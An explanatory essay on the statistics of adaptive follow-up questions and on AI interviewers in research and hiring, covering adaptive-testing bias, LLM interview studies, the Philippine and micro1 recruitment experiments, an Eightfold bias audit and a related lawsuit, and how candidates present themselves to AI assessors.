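A judge who counts mistakes without considering how many questions each person was asked will be biased against the person who was asked more. Suppose two people are equally able, and each makes a slip, such as a wrong date, on 20% of follow-up questions. An interviewer doubts one of them because of an odd gap in a résumé and asks that person five follow-ups, but asks the other only one. The chance of at least one slip is 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67% for the doubted person and 20% for the other. The expected number of slips is 1 for the doubted person and 0.2 for the other, so the extra questions make the interviewer's doubt look justified.

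Dividing by the number of questions removes this bias, because each person's slip rate then averages 20%. The rate is a rough measure for the person with one question, who can only score 0% or 100%.

The remedy works here because the interviewer fixed the number of questions before anyone answered. If the answers determine when the questioning stops, the rate per question is biased too. The table shows the rate a judge would calculate, on average, for people who all slip 20% of the time.

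| Rule for follow-ups | Questions per person | Average slip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Always one | 1 | 20% |
| Always five | 5 | 20% |
| One, then four more only after a slip | 1.8 | 7% |
| Up to five, stopping at the first slip | 3.4 | 36% |

Under the third rule, four out of five people give one good answer and finish with a perfect record. The others slip and get four more questions, which makes the slip a smaller share of their answers. Under the last rule, a slip ends the interview, so the person can't reduce its share by answering more questions.

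*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) explains that when a bad first impression leads to a smaller second sample, it keeps more weight in the final average than an equally good first impression does. In *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) proved that averages are too low under natural conditions of this kind, such as when a clinical trial assigns more patients to treatments that start well. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) shows that other rules make an average too high, such as stopping as soon as it reaches a high target.

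This doesn't contradict the cancellation argument, which is about how probable the transcript is for each level of ability, not about simple averages. A judge who uses those probabilities treats one good answer as weak evidence, not as a slip rate of zero. For example, the judge could start as if each person had already made two slips in ten questions, which is typical, and add the new answers to that. The average estimates under the last two rules then become 19.6% and 20.6%. They are this close to 20% partly because the people in the example really are typical. For someone who slips much more or less often, the judge would need more questions before the estimate moved far enough.

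### How adaptive selection exploits errors

The cancellation argument also assumes that the judge knows how likely each answer is at each level of ability. In practice, someone has to estimate these probabilities, and adaptive selection favors questions whose quality the estimates exaggerate.

Suppose two questions both have a true discrimination of 1, and a person has an even chance of answering either correctly. Each question then has a true information value of 0.25. If small errors put the estimated discriminations at 1.2 and 0.8, the estimated information values are 0.36 and 0.16. The test selects the first question and overestimates the information it gains by 44%. Even if the errors average out over the whole bank, they don't over the questions that the test selects.

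Olea and colleagues measured this effect in simulations. They estimated the properties of a bank of questions from samples of 500, 1,000 or 2,000 simulated people, then ran adaptive tests and tests with randomly chosen questions. With small samples, the adaptive tests overstated their own precision by up to 40% over wide ranges of ability. The problem was worse in adaptive tests than in random ones. It also grew as the bank got larger relative to the length of the test, because a larger bank gives the test more chances to pick questions that look better than they are due to estimation errors. Part of the advantage usually claimed for adaptive tests, such as measuring as well with 15 questions as with 25, may therefore not be real.

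Fink and colleagues describe two consequences. A test that stops when it seems precise enough will stop too early. Ability estimates can also be off by 0.3 standard deviations or more, mainly for people with very high or very low ability.

An LLM interviewer that ranks questions by predicted answers could make the same kind of error. In the database example, 70% of the people who don't know the point agree that an index would help. If the interviewer wrongly predicts that only 10% of them will agree, its estimate of the leading question's gain rises from 0.07 bits to 0.52, well above the neutral question's 0.19, so it will ask the leading question. An LLM can also generate any number of questions, which is similar to having a very large question bank.

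Several remedies from adaptive testing could carry over:

- **Treat question quality as uncertain.** Fink and colleagues compared three ways of doing this in simulations. The best was a fully Bayesian method, which works with a range of plausible values for each question instead of a single estimate.
- **Ignore estimated discrimination when choosing.** In a comparison by Willse that Olea and colleagues summarize, picking the question whose difficulty was closest to the person's estimated ability gave a nearly unbiased picture of precision. The cost is a somewhat less accurate test.
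- **Use separate estimates to choose and to score.** Willse also tested this form of role separation, in which a question that looked good by luck in one set of estimates gets no extra credit from the other.
- **Start at random.** In simulations for *A multidimensional Elo method for online item calibration*, which updated question difficulties during testing, fully adaptive selection made the errors for very easy and very hard questions three to four times as large. In the same design, a random start followed by a late adaptive phase improved the ability estimates without this damage.

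### What an hour of adaptive questions revealed about 46 people

Adaptive follow-ups look less useful in experiments with real people than in the game of 20 Questions. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) had an LLM interview 46 adults by text for about an hour. It asked ten core questions on set themes, such as fears and value conflicts, and then three to five adaptive follow-ups. Afterwards, each person answered 25 dilemmas with no correct answer, such as how to share money or deal with an unreliable friend.

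A different model, GPT-5, then tried to predict each person's answers from the transcript. For 26 of the participants, Su and colleagues could compare a version with the adaptive follow-ups to one with four questions that were the same for everyone, such as when the person had broken a rule they usually followed.

| What the prediction used | People | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Core answers and adaptive follow-ups | 26 | 40.2% |
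| Core answers and fixed follow-ups | 26 | 39.4% |
| Core answers and adaptive follow-ups | 46 | 40.0% |
| Core answers only | 46 | 39.5% |
| The interviewer's summary | 46 | 38.8% |
| No information about the person | 46 | 39.2% |
| The other participants' most common answer | 46 | 40.7% |

Adaptive follow-ups gave better predictions for 12 people and fixed ones for 14. The average difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 points in favour of fixed questions to 4 points in favour of adaptive ones. More strikingly, predictions made after an hour of conversation were barely better than those made with no information at all.

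Su and colleagues then used Claude Opus 5.5 to find out where the predictions had gone wrong. In one audit, it reviewed 453 wrong predictions on the multiple-choice dilemmas, using the transcript, the person's real answer and GPT-5's reasoning for each. In 85% of them, it found nothing in the transcript that favoured the person's choice over the alternatives, so GPT-5 had seldom overlooked or misread useful evidence.

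In the other audit, Claude saw only the transcripts and the dilemmas. It found relevant evidence for 52% of the 782 combinations of person and dilemma, but most of it was indirect. In only nine combinations had the person said something explicit about that kind of situation. Where there was evidence, the option it supported matched the person's real choice 35% of the time, while the most common answer matched it in 48% of the same cases.

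The two audits also show that a second reader shouldn't see the outcome, because a judge who knows it can easily find passages that seem to have predicted it. When Claude knew the outcome, it found evidence behind 63% of a sample of 60 correct predictions, but only 15% of the wrong ones. When Claude didn't know the outcome, GPT-5's accuracy was nearly the same whether Claude had found evidence (43%) or not (41%).

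The transcripts were more useful for predicting personality type. Participants had reported their type on the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, which sorts people into 16 types. Given two guesses per person, GPT-5 was right for 15 of the 46 people from the core answers alone and for 25 with the adaptive follow-ups added. Among the 26 who answered both kinds of follow-up, it was right for 17 with the adaptive questions and 12 with the fixed ones. The adaptive questions had no such advantage on the Big Five traits, another personality measure, where GPT-5 placed people on the correct side of the midpoint about 62% of the time with adaptive questions and 63% with fixed ones. Su and colleagues treat the Myers-Briggs result as supporting evidence only, because the types are coarse and many people reported two.

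The most likely explanation for the contrast is what the interviewer was trying to learn. Its instructions were to understand the person as fully as possible and to follow up on anything unclear, inconsistent, emotional or characteristic, with no mention of the dilemmas. In terms of the formula, it chose questions to learn about one θ, and GPT-5 then had to predict a different one. Aiming the questions at the dilemmas might not be enough, though, because the fixed questions were closer to the dilemmas and GPT-5 cited the answers to them more often, but its predictions were no more accurate.

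Some of the dilemmas may also have been close to unpredictable. Five pairs of dilemmas presented the same trade-off in two forms, and participants took the same side in only 33% of these pairs. If people's choices depend that much on the details of a scenario, general questions about their values can't reveal much about what they will choose.

The experiment also had only 26 people, so it can't rule out a small benefit from adaptive follow-ups. The fixed questions and answers were somewhat shorter, and people answered them after the dilemmas, which may have influenced what they said. Two LLMs from different companies labelled the evidence and mostly agreed, but no person checked their labels. The interviewer had no expected gains to calculate and picked its follow-ups by judgement, the method that did worse in 20 Questions. The results therefore count only against a common way of writing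 adaptive follow-ups.

### Where adaptive questions have helped

Adaptive questions have worked best on tasks with a clear target and few questions. Choudhury and colleagues also tried their method on film tastes, asking each of 200 simulated users five multiple-choice questions. It led to better recommendations than questions the LLM simply made up. It kept its advantage when a different LLM played the user, so the interviewer didn't need a perfect model of how the user would answer. But the paired dilemmas suggest that an LLM with a written profile is more consistent than most people.

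Su and colleagues cite several experiments that fit this pattern. Wang, Wu and Zeevi found that adaptive questioning beat the alternatives only when there were few questions, which makes sense because a long fixed list eventually yields the same information. Survey research has found that AI follow-ups improve the quality and coverage of answers, but hasn't shown that they improve predictions about the person. Deng and colleagues predicted people's product ratings from adaptive AI interviews and from fixed questionnaires, and found no difference in accuracy.

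More questions don't necessarily produce better answers. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 41 students to a text interview with either an AI or a person who had some interviewing experience but was not an expert. Both had the same guide and could adapt their follow-ups. The AI asked an average of 31 questions and the human interviewers 14, mostly because the AI took 3 seconds to write a question and the humans took 39. Students wrote 65% more text for the AI, but their answers were no more specific. On a scale from 1 to 5, specificity averaged 3.6 with the AI and 3.8 with the human interviewers, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI was a small model, and a stronger one might have asked better questions.

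Seven of the 20 AI interviews reached the researchers' limit of 44 questions, so the number of questions depended partly on that limit rather than on what the students said. A judge who counted slips or good examples in these transcripts would partly be measuring the effect of the limit. Five students, all interviewed by the AI, also used a button to skip questions, 22 times in total. Guven and colleagues can't tell whether the follow-ups had become repetitive or whether it is easier to refuse a machine. A judge needs a rule for skipped questions in either case, because treating them as failures would penalize people for how long the interviewer kept asking.

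## Job interviews: AI that only asks, and AI that also rates

Employers already use AI interviewers to fill real jobs, and some of these systems also rate the candidates. In a large experiment in the Philippines, an AI asked the questions and human recruiters judged the answers. On micro1, an online recruitment platform, an AI asks the questions, rates each of the candidate's skills and sends a report to a recruiter. Eightfold, a hiring software company, offers an AI Interviewer that also asks and rates.

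| Arrangement | Who asks | Who rates the answers | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philippine experiment, AI group | AI | A recruiter | The same recruiter |
| Philippine experiment, human group | A recruiter | The same recruiter | The same recruiter |
| micro1 | AI | AI | A recruiter picks finalists, and a hiring manager passes or fails them |
| Eightfold | AI | AI | The employer's recruiters and hiring managers |

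Researchers tracked the Philippine applicants after they started their jobs. Other researchers compared how people shortlisted with and without micro1's report did in a later interview with a human manager. The public evidence on Eightfold's product is a bias audit, which compares the scores of different demographic groups.

### An AI that asked and recruiters who decided

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm that hires customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. Between March and June 2025, the firm received 70,884 applications for entry-level jobs, of which 67,056 were eligible. A random draw put each eligible application in one of three groups:

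- **AI interviewer (40,103 applications):** a voice agent called Anna AI interviewed the applicant by phone. It said at the start that it was an AI and that a human would make the decision.
- **Human interviewer (13,557):** a recruiter interviewed the applicant by phone or in person.
- **Choice (13,396):** the applicant chose between the two.

The AI and the recruiters followed the same interview guide. It covered up to 14 topics, including commuting, shift work, career goals and experience, and allowed follow-up questions tailored to the applicant. A full interview took 10 to 20 minutes. Applicants then took a standardized test of language and analytical skills. A recruiter reviewed the transcript, the recording and the test results, rated the interview on a three-point scale and decided whether to make an offer.

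| Per 10,000 applications | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 870 | 973 | 12% |
| Started the job | 563 | 662 | 18% |
| Still employed after a month | 462 | 542 | 17% |

With this many applications, the difference in offers is unlikely to be due to chance. The true difference is probably between about 50 and 160 offers per 10,000 applications. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, gives 18% for the last row, a figure from a newer version of the paper. In the latest version, which first appeared in July 2026, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also report that workers hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

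The firm's own recruiters had expected different results. In a survey, 61% predicted that AI-led interviews would be of lower quality, and 48% predicted that fewer of the people hired would stay.

### Whether the recruiters just became more lenient

Recruiters rated AI-led interviews higher than the ones they had conducted themselves, giving fewer low ratings and more medium ones, but the same share of high ratings. The AI may have collected better evidence, or recruiters may have been easier on people they had not met.

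Leniency does not seem to be the whole explanation, because it should have made the extra hires weaker. Instead, of the applicants who accepted an offer, 73% in the AI group started work, compared with 69% in the human group. Of those who started, about 82% in each group were still employed a month later, so the AI group's advantage arose before the first day of work and then held steady. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* says that people who had started the job were 6% more likely to stay if an AI had interviewed them, but that figure is for everyone who accepted an offer.

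After receiving an offer, applicants had to pass further checks by the client company and complete training before starting work. Recruiters may have picked more suitable people from the AI-led interviews. A fuller conversation about pay and shifts may also have left applicants better prepared for the job, which could have improved the outcome even if recruiters were no better at judging applicants.

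### The experiment changed two things at once

In the human group, the recruiter who asked the questions also judged the answers, while in the AI group a recruiter judged a conversation that the AI had led. Because the experiment changed both who asked the questions and whether the interviewer also judged the answers, its results can't show how much of the increase in offers came from the AI's questions and how much from having a judge who had not asked them.

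The experiment would have benefited from another group in which one recruiter interviewed the applicant and another made the decision. Part of this comparison is still possible because other recruiters could rate a sample of the recorded human-led interviews. The recruiters also knew when an AI had led the interview. New raters could use transcripts that don't identify the interviewer, although the AI's style might still reveal it.

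The transcripts suggest that combining the roles did affect the human-led interviews. Jabarian and Henkel used an LLM to classify 34,109 transcripts. Recruiters ended about a quarter of their interviews early because the applicant didn't meet a requirement, such as living close enough. The AI did so in about 7% of its interviews. A recruiter who has already decided to reject someone has little reason to go on, and stopping saves everyone time, but any second reader then has no answers on the later topics.

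This helps explain why the AI's interviews covered more topics, an average of 6.8 of the 14 compared with 5.5 for the recruiters. Half of the AI's interviews covered at least ten topics, compared with a quarter of the recruiters'. The gap was much smaller for comprehensive interviews, which Jabarian and Henkel define as those that open and close naturally, cover at least eight topics and have an engaged applicant. These made up 42% of the AI's interviews and 39% of the recruiters'.

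### What the AI drew out of applicants

Jabarian and Henkel also looked at how applicants spoke. In the human-led interviews, applicants were more likely to get an offer if the conversation had more exchanges and if they used a richer vocabulary. They were less likely to get one if they often said things like "uh-huh" or asked many questions. The AI-led interviews had more of the features that went with offers and fewer of those that went with rejections. Complex sentences were one exception. Poets&Quants for Execs' *AI Did The Job Interview. The Results Shocked Everyone* quotes Jabarian as saying that humans were slightly better at getting applicants to use them.

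The researchers conclude that the AI elicited more information relevant to hiring, but "relevant" here means associated with recruiters' decisions, not with doing the job well. In a human-led interview, the decision can also shape the interview, rather than the other way around. A recruiter who likes an applicant keeps talking, which produces more exchanges and topics, and one who has lost interest wraps up.

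The figures for topics fit this explanation. In the human-led interviews, each extra topic was associated with a 3.6-point higher chance of an offer. After Jabarian and Henkel adjusted for test scores, the applicant's background and the recruiter, that fell to 0.7 points, too small to distinguish from zero. A comprehensive interview still predicted an offer after the same adjustments, though much less strongly.

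The 2026 version emphasizes consistency more. It describes the AI's interviews as more structured than the recruiters' but still responsive to each applicant. *When Consistency Beats Intelligence*, an unsigned blog post about a January 2026 version, reports that the AI's questions followed the guide more closely, with a similarity score of 0.59 against 0.43 for the recruiters' questions. If one recruiter is thorough and another is in a hurry, two equally good applicants leave very different records, and whoever judges them has to guess how much of the difference comes from the interviewer. A consistent interviewer removes some of that guesswork.

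Recruiters seem to have relied less on interviews they had not led. When deciding whether to make an AI-interviewed applicant an offer, they gave less weight to their own rating of the interview and more to the language test. According to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, they also needed about twice as long to review an AI-led interview as one they had led themselves, whose content they already knew.

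### How far the Philippine results carry

About 7% of the AI's interviews had technical failures, and in 5% the applicant refused to keep talking to an AI. The main results include these applicants, because Jabarian and Henkel compared everyone assigned to each group. Among applicants who could choose, 78% chose the AI, and they had lower test scores than those who chose a person. An employer that lets applicants choose should therefore expect the two groups to differ before the interviews begin.

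In a follow-up survey, 3.3% of applicants interviewed by the AI reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0% of those interviewed by a person. Only 14% of recipients completed the survey, so this is weaker evidence than the hiring results.

All the jobs were entry-level customer service positions, which many people leave quickly, and staying for a month is a low standard. The jobs also require talking to strangers on the phone in English, so a phone interview tests part of the work directly and would reveal less about an accountant. PSG supplied the data but had no role in the analysis. On 1 August 2025, after the experiment, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory position there as Chief AI Economist.

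### An AI that asks, rates and reports

micro1's AI interviews candidates and also judges them. Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, describe the steps:

1. The system reads the job description, lists the skills the job requires and plans an interview around them.
2. It talks to the candidate for 30 to 40 minutes. It opens with one question on each skill and then writes follow-ups to find out how well the candidate understands it. Candidates for technical jobs also do a short coding task.
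3. An LLM reads the transcript and the code and rates each skill as Not Familiar, Junior, Mid-level or Senior.
4. A recruiter receives the ratings, an overall score from 0 to 100, a score from automated proctoring, and a link to the video and transcript.

Recruiters usually don't open the link. PSG's recruiters reviewed the conversation itself, but a recruiter on micro1 mostly sees the AI's assessment. If a follow-up question gave away an answer and the AI gave the candidate credit for it, a recruiter who saw only the assessment couldn't tell.

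Rating a finished transcript is similar to a second read, which was stricter than turn-by-turn grading in the Illinois exam by Challen and Zilles. But micro1 keeps its prompts secret, so outsiders can't check whether the rating model discounts hints or sees any assessment made during the interview. Two of the four authors, Ali Ansari and Nima Yazdani, are affiliated with micro1.

### Two experiments with the AI's report

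For the first experiment, Aka and colleagues advertised four technical jobs and invited all 4,323 applicants to an AI interview. They randomly split the 1,108 who completed it into two groups. Recruiters for one group saw each candidate's résumé and a score for how well its keywords matched the job. Recruiters for the other group also saw the AI's report. The recruiters for each group chose finalists. A hiring manager then interviewed the finalists without seeing the report or knowing which group they came from.

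The second experiment tested the whole process on one junior web developer job. Of 34,493 applicants, a random 25,536 received an invitation to the AI interview, and the rest went straight to a recruiter. The recruiters for each group chose 35 finalists for the same kind of blind interview.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| What differed at random | Whether recruiters saw the AI's report | Whether applicants had to do the AI interview |
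| Finalists | 140 | 70 |
| Passed, chosen without the AI's report | 29% | 34% |
| Passed, chosen with the AI's report | 46% | 54% |
| Gap in percentage points | 17.5 | 20.0 |
| Standard error | 8.5 | 11.8 |

The standard error shows how much an estimate would vary by chance if someone repeated the experiment. The true value usually lies within about two standard errors of the estimate, so the gap could be between 1 and 34 points in the first experiment and between −3 and 43 in the second. In the second experiment, 19 of the 35 finalists chosen with the report passed, compared with 12 of the other 35. If three of those 19 had failed, the gap would have fallen from 20 points to 11.

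Aka and colleagues also shuffled the finalists between the groups 5,000 times to check how often chance alone would produce such gaps. A gap at least as large as the real one came up 3.4% of the time in the first experiment and 14.9% of the time in the second. Adjusting for differences such as age and résumé score raised the estimates to 28.7 and 26.2 points and made both unlikely to be due to chance. In all of these figures, finalists who didn't turn up count as failures.

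The first experiment provides clearer evidence about the report's effect because every candidate in it had completed the AI interview. Recruiters who saw the report chose finalists with slightly weaker résumés but stronger skill ratings than recruiters who did not see it. The share of finalists rated at least Mid-level on every skill was 25 percentage points higher than the 23% in the group without the report. However, each recruiter worked with only one group, so some of the gap may reflect differences in how well the recruiters chose candidates.

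In the second experiment, several things differed between the groups. Recruiters with the report could also choose from almost three times as many applicants, and picking 35 people from a larger pool should yield better ones. Aka and colleagues estimated by simulation that this could account for 0 to 4.5 points of the gap. In practice, these recruiters also ignored everyone who had not finished the AI interview, so their finalists had all shown some persistence.

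### Three in four applicants didn't finish

In both experiments, only about 25% of the people invited to the AI interview completed it. For the junior job, that left out about 19,000 applicants. The interview costs the employer very little, but it takes each applicant at least half an hour, before anyone has looked at their application.

If the strongest applicants dropped out, the employer would lose out even if the AI rated everyone else perfectly. Aka and colleagues found only small differences between people who finished and people who didn't. Women were about 1.5 percentage points more likely than men to drop out. People with weaker résumés and people with more experience were also slightly more likely to do so. Together, all the characteristics they measured explained less than 1% of the variation in who dropped out.

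They looked at LinkedIn profiles five months later. Of the people who had not finished the interview, 16% reported a new job, compared with 21% of those who had finished and failed. Neither group had passed micro1's interview, so the difference suggests that those who finished were searching harder. Dropouts may be a bigger concern for other employers. Aka and colleagues cite an experiment by Avery and others with about 3,000 applicants for American technology jobs, in which requiring an AI-assessed interview cut the share who continued by about 53%. The most qualified applicants and women were the most likely to be put off.

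### An expert who checked the ratings

In the second experiment, 21% of the people who finished the interview for a technical job had listed on their résumés at least one required skill that the AI rated as Not Familiar, and 7.5% had listed three. A check of 720 earlier micro1 candidates gave almost the same result. Aka and colleagues call this misreporting, which is accurate only if the AI's ratings are right.

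A senior software developer hired to test the ratings had no connection with micro1 and didn't see the AI's scores. The developer reviewed 60 recorded AI interviews and decided, for each of three skills, whether the candidate had shown any ability. The developer agreed with the AI on 173 of the 180 decisions, or 96.1%. In the other seven, the AI had given the candidate some credit and the developer had not.

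This is good evidence that the AI can recognise a complete lack of demonstrated skill in a record. But the developer judged the same answers to the same questions, so the check can't reveal a fault in the questions. Suppose 100 candidates list React, a tool for building websites, and 90 of them know it. The interviewer's question about it is so confusing that 10 of those 90 can't answer. The AI rates 20 people as Not Familiar, and the developer, reading the same failed answers, agrees 100% of the time. Yet half of the people who seem to have misreported a skill were telling the truth.

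A question that gave away its answer would cause the opposite error, because the AI and the expert could both give the candidate credit for that answer. The seven disagreements all suggest that the expert was a little stricter than the AI, but there are too few to tell whether hints contributed.

The check was also easier than the AI's real task. The developer only had to separate some ability from none, while micro1's pass mark for the junior job required at least a Mid-level rating on all three skills. Agreement on the lowest rating doesn't show that the AI can tell Junior from Mid-level. The same developer could have used all four levels, and an interviewer could have tested the AI's questions by questioning some of the candidates again.

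### What the blind final interview adds

In the first experiment, the final interview did part of that second job by producing new answers. If the AI had led a candidate to an answer or confused one with a bad question, that mistake could not reach the manager's interview through the transcript or the ratings. The managers knew nothing about the experiment, so they also had no earlier score to stick to, unlike the LLM judges that Kapetanovic and colleagues tested.

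The AI also interviewed and rated candidates whose recruiters never saw its report, and neither the recruiters nor the managers knew those ratings. Aka and colleagues report that managers passed about 54% of highly rated candidates whether or not recruiters had seen the report. Only 29% of all finalists in the group without the report passed, so those with lower ratings must have done worse. The AI's ratings therefore predicted how candidates would perform in a separate conversation with someone else.

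The AI's reports are probably best at predicting who will pass the final interview when candidates have little experience. Aka and colleagues trained and tested a statistical model on 4,372 earlier candidates who had done both interviews. Given one junior candidate who passed the final interview and one who failed, the model ranked the one who passed higher 62% of the time using only ordinary information such as the résumé. Guessing would give 50%. Adding the AI's report raised the figure to 79%. For more senior jobs, it rose only from 78% to 86%, because the résumés were more informative.

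The final interview is also a conversation, so people who are quick and confident in conversation may do better with both the AI and the manager than people who need time to think, regardless of how well they work. Aka and colleagues had no information about how well anyone worked after being hired. The Philippine experiment is stronger on this point because it followed people into the job, but its judges knew who had asked the questions.

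The managers also met only the finalists, so a capable candidate whom the AI had confused and the recruiter then passed over would not appear among the failures. An employer could estimate how often this happens by sending a few randomly chosen low-rated candidates to the final interview.

### What a New York bias audit measures

New York City's Local Law 144 regulates automated hiring tools. According to *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026), employers have had to get an independent bias audit every year since July 2023, publish the results, and give candidates ten business days' notice before using a tool. State auditors called the city's enforcement ineffective in December 2025, and Mills reports that the city has since begun to investigate on its own initiative and issue fines.

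Such an audit covers Eightfold's AI Interviewer. The product drafts questions and scoring criteria from a job description, and the employer can change them. It asks a follow-up question if it rates an answer as incomplete, and after the interview it helps assess the candidate against the criteria. Its assessment of an answer therefore affects both the next question and the result.

Eightfold's *AI Interviewer, audited for bias. Published in full* (2026) presents the audit by BABL AI, an auditing firm in Iowa. Eightfold carried out the tests itself, and BABL AI audited them along with the company's governance and its assessment of risks. The product passed all three parts. The comparison of scores uses a measure called the impact ratio, which takes three steps:

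1. Find the median score of all candidates, which is the score in the middle when everyone is in order.
2. For each group, work out the scoring rate, meaning the share of the group at or above that median.
3. Divide each group's scoring rate by the highest group's scoring rate.

Suppose 150 of 200 men (75%) and 60 of 100 women (60%) reach the median. The women's impact ratio is 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of possible discrimination, a guideline known as the four-fifths rule, so the ratio in this example is exactly at that threshold. In Eightfold's audit, 75.4% of men and 74.7% of women reached the median, a ratio of 0.99. People under 40 had a ratio of 0.90 compared with people over 40. These results come from real interviews in 2025, although Eightfold had to infer people's ages.

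### Gaps in the score comparison

The gender result leaves out 1,235 people whose gender Eightfold didn't know, 43% of the total. The published counts imply that about 69% of them reached the median, a lower share than for either men or women. People who don't state their gender evidently differ from those who do, so the ratio of 0.99 may not hold for everyone.

Comparing how many people reach the median can also miss differences among higher scores. About 73% of Eightfold's candidates scored at or above the median, so more than a fifth of all candidates must have had exactly the median score. The audit counts them the same as the top scorers. For example, if 75 of 100 men and 75 of 100 women reach the median, the impact ratio is 1.00. But if 30 of the men and only 10 of the women get the top score, the ratio for an employer who only calls back people with that score is 10 / 30, or 0.33.

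Eightfold didn't have enough real data on race, so it used simulated candidates. An LLM played 12 candidates in interviews, under names that Eightfold generated for each racial group. All seven groups had ratios of at least 0.96. This is a reasonable test of whether the system reacts to a name, but not of how it treats real people from those groups, who may differ in accent, in how they tell a story, or in how readily they talk about their achievements. The audit also didn't cover disability or national origin, both of which can affect how someone comes across in a spoken interview.

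### Whether the audit examined the interview itself

Eightfold lists no test of the questions or follow-ups. The audit compared the final scores, and its other two parts looked at who in the company is responsible for fairness and how the company tracks risks.

The real interviews give some indirect information about the questioning. If the AI's follow-ups had confused women more than men, women would probably have scored lower, and the ratio would have fallen. But a good ratio can also result from two errors that cancel out. For example, the questions might put women at a disadvantage and the rating model might then mark them generously. An auditor would have to look at the transcripts to find these errors.

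Some faults don't change the ratio because they affect every candidate. If the AI gave away the answer in every follow-up, all candidates would score higher and every ratio could still be 1.00. The audit would correctly report no bias, even though the scores would mean very little. An AI that stopped questioning every candidate too soon would also pass.

The system decides who gets follow-up questions, which can give some candidates an advantage. Suppose two candidates give equally incomplete answers, one in a fluent paragraph and the other in short, hesitant sentences. If the system treats the fluent answer as complete, only the hesitant candidate gets a second chance. If it instead stops questioning the hesitant candidate sooner, the fluent one has the advantage. Comparing the number of follow-ups that fluent and hesitant candidates receive after answers of similar quality would show which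 of these happens, if either does.

Employers can also change the questions and the scoring criteria. An audit of interviews from many employers doesn't show that a particular employer's version is fair, because that version might include a question that few people from one group can answer well.

### A lawsuit about a different Eightfold score

*Kistler v. Eightfold* is a lawsuit about whether job applicants have a right to see and correct what an AI system reports about them. In their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2026), Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik argue that Eightfold compiles consumer reports, much as a credit agency or background-check company does. If so, the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act would entitle applicants to notice and a chance to dispute errors before an employer turned them down because of such a report.

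The complaint is about Eightfold's Match Score, which predicts how well someone fits a job on a scale of 0 to 5. The plaintiffs say Eightfold bases the score on the application, the employer's data and outside sources such as LinkedIn. Kistler was not invited to interview for any of the jobs, so the case doesn't directly challenge how the AI Interviewer questions or rates people.

Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) notes that the case began in a California state court and is now in federal court. In April 2026, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss it. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), the company argued that the Act doesn't cover software that analyses information people provide for an employer's internal use. On 1 October, Mills still described the case as undecided.

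That defence would fit an AI interview better than it fits the Match Score, because the candidate supplies the answers and the employer asked for them. A ruling against Eightfold based on its use of outside data might therefore not apply to interview ratings. If the court ruled more broadly and candidates could dispute a rating, they would need to see the questions as well as their own answers, since a low rating may result from a question nobody could have understood.

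## Candidates who adapt to an AI judge

Job candidates rarely know how an AI will rate them, so they tailor their answers to what they guess it will score highly. Some let another AI write their answers, and others withdraw before the interview starts.

### More analytical for an AI

Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, examined this kind of guess in 12 studies with 13,342 participants. They told some people that an AI or algorithm would assess them and others that a person would, then asked them to describe themselves. People who expected an AI described themselves as more analytical and less intuitive.

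| Study | People | Measure | AI assessor | Human assessor | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot: real freelance job | 278 | Self-rating from 1 (intuitive) to 7 (analytical) | 4.41 | 4.02 | d = 0.25 |
| 1: imagined college application | 513 | Agreement with analytical statements, 1 to 7 | 6.00 | 5.59 | d = 0.44 |
| 2: imagined job application | 1,166 | Self-rating from 1 (thinking) to 7 (feeling) | 2.54 | 3.00 | d = 0.30 |
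| 3: two rounds, days apart (first round shown) | 1,138 | Agreement with analytical statements, 1 to 7 | 5.85 | 5.60 | d = 0.26 |
| 4: application to a real research pool | 1,789 | Ranking of own qualities, 10 (most analytical) to 26 | 16 | 18 | r = 0.11 |
| 5a: same task | 2,321 | Same ranking | 18 | 20 | r = 0.10 |
| 5b: same task | 2,370 | Same ranking | 19 | 20 | r = 0.06 |
| 6: same task | 2,330 | Same ranking | 18 | 20 | r = 0.15 |

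The measure d gives the gap in standard deviations. If d is 0.30, a randomly chosen person who expects an AI describes themselves as more analytical than a randomly chosen person who expects a human about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The r values for the rankings are also small. Four more replications gave d values between 0.22 and 0.72.

The pilot and Studies 1 to 3 measured self-reports, and Studies 1 and 2 asked about imagined applications. In Studies 4 to 6, people ranked eight qualities, four analytical and four intuitive, and the researchers added up the ranks of the analytical ones. The ranking helped decide who entered a real research pool, so people had a reason to choose carefully, but they were still describing themselves. None of the studies included an interview, so they can't show whether people also answer questions differently.

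In Study 3, a third of the participants described themselves without any assessor. They averaged 5.42 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.60 for a human assessor and 5.85 for an AI. People try to look better to anyone who judges them, but the change was more than twice as large for an AI. University of St.Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* (2025) quotes de Bellis: "We become what we believe AI wants to see". That is a rather strong claim for a shift of less than half a point.

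### Changing the belief changes the behaviour

People seem to think an AI gives more weight to analytical qualities than a human assessor does. In Study 1, participants rated the AI's emphasis on these qualities at 5.79 out of 7 and the human's at 4.19. Those who held the belief more strongly also shifted more, but this is only a correlation, so Goergen and colleagues tried to change the belief directly.

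In Study 5a, one group wrote down reasons why their expectations of the algorithm might be wrong. Their median ranking was 20, the same as for people with a human assessor, while people who expected the algorithm but didn't do this exercise had a median of 18. In Study 5b, participants read that it was a misjudgement to think an algorithm can't process emotions, and were asked for a reason why it might focus on emotions. They presented themselves as more intuitive than people with a human assessor did (21 against 20).

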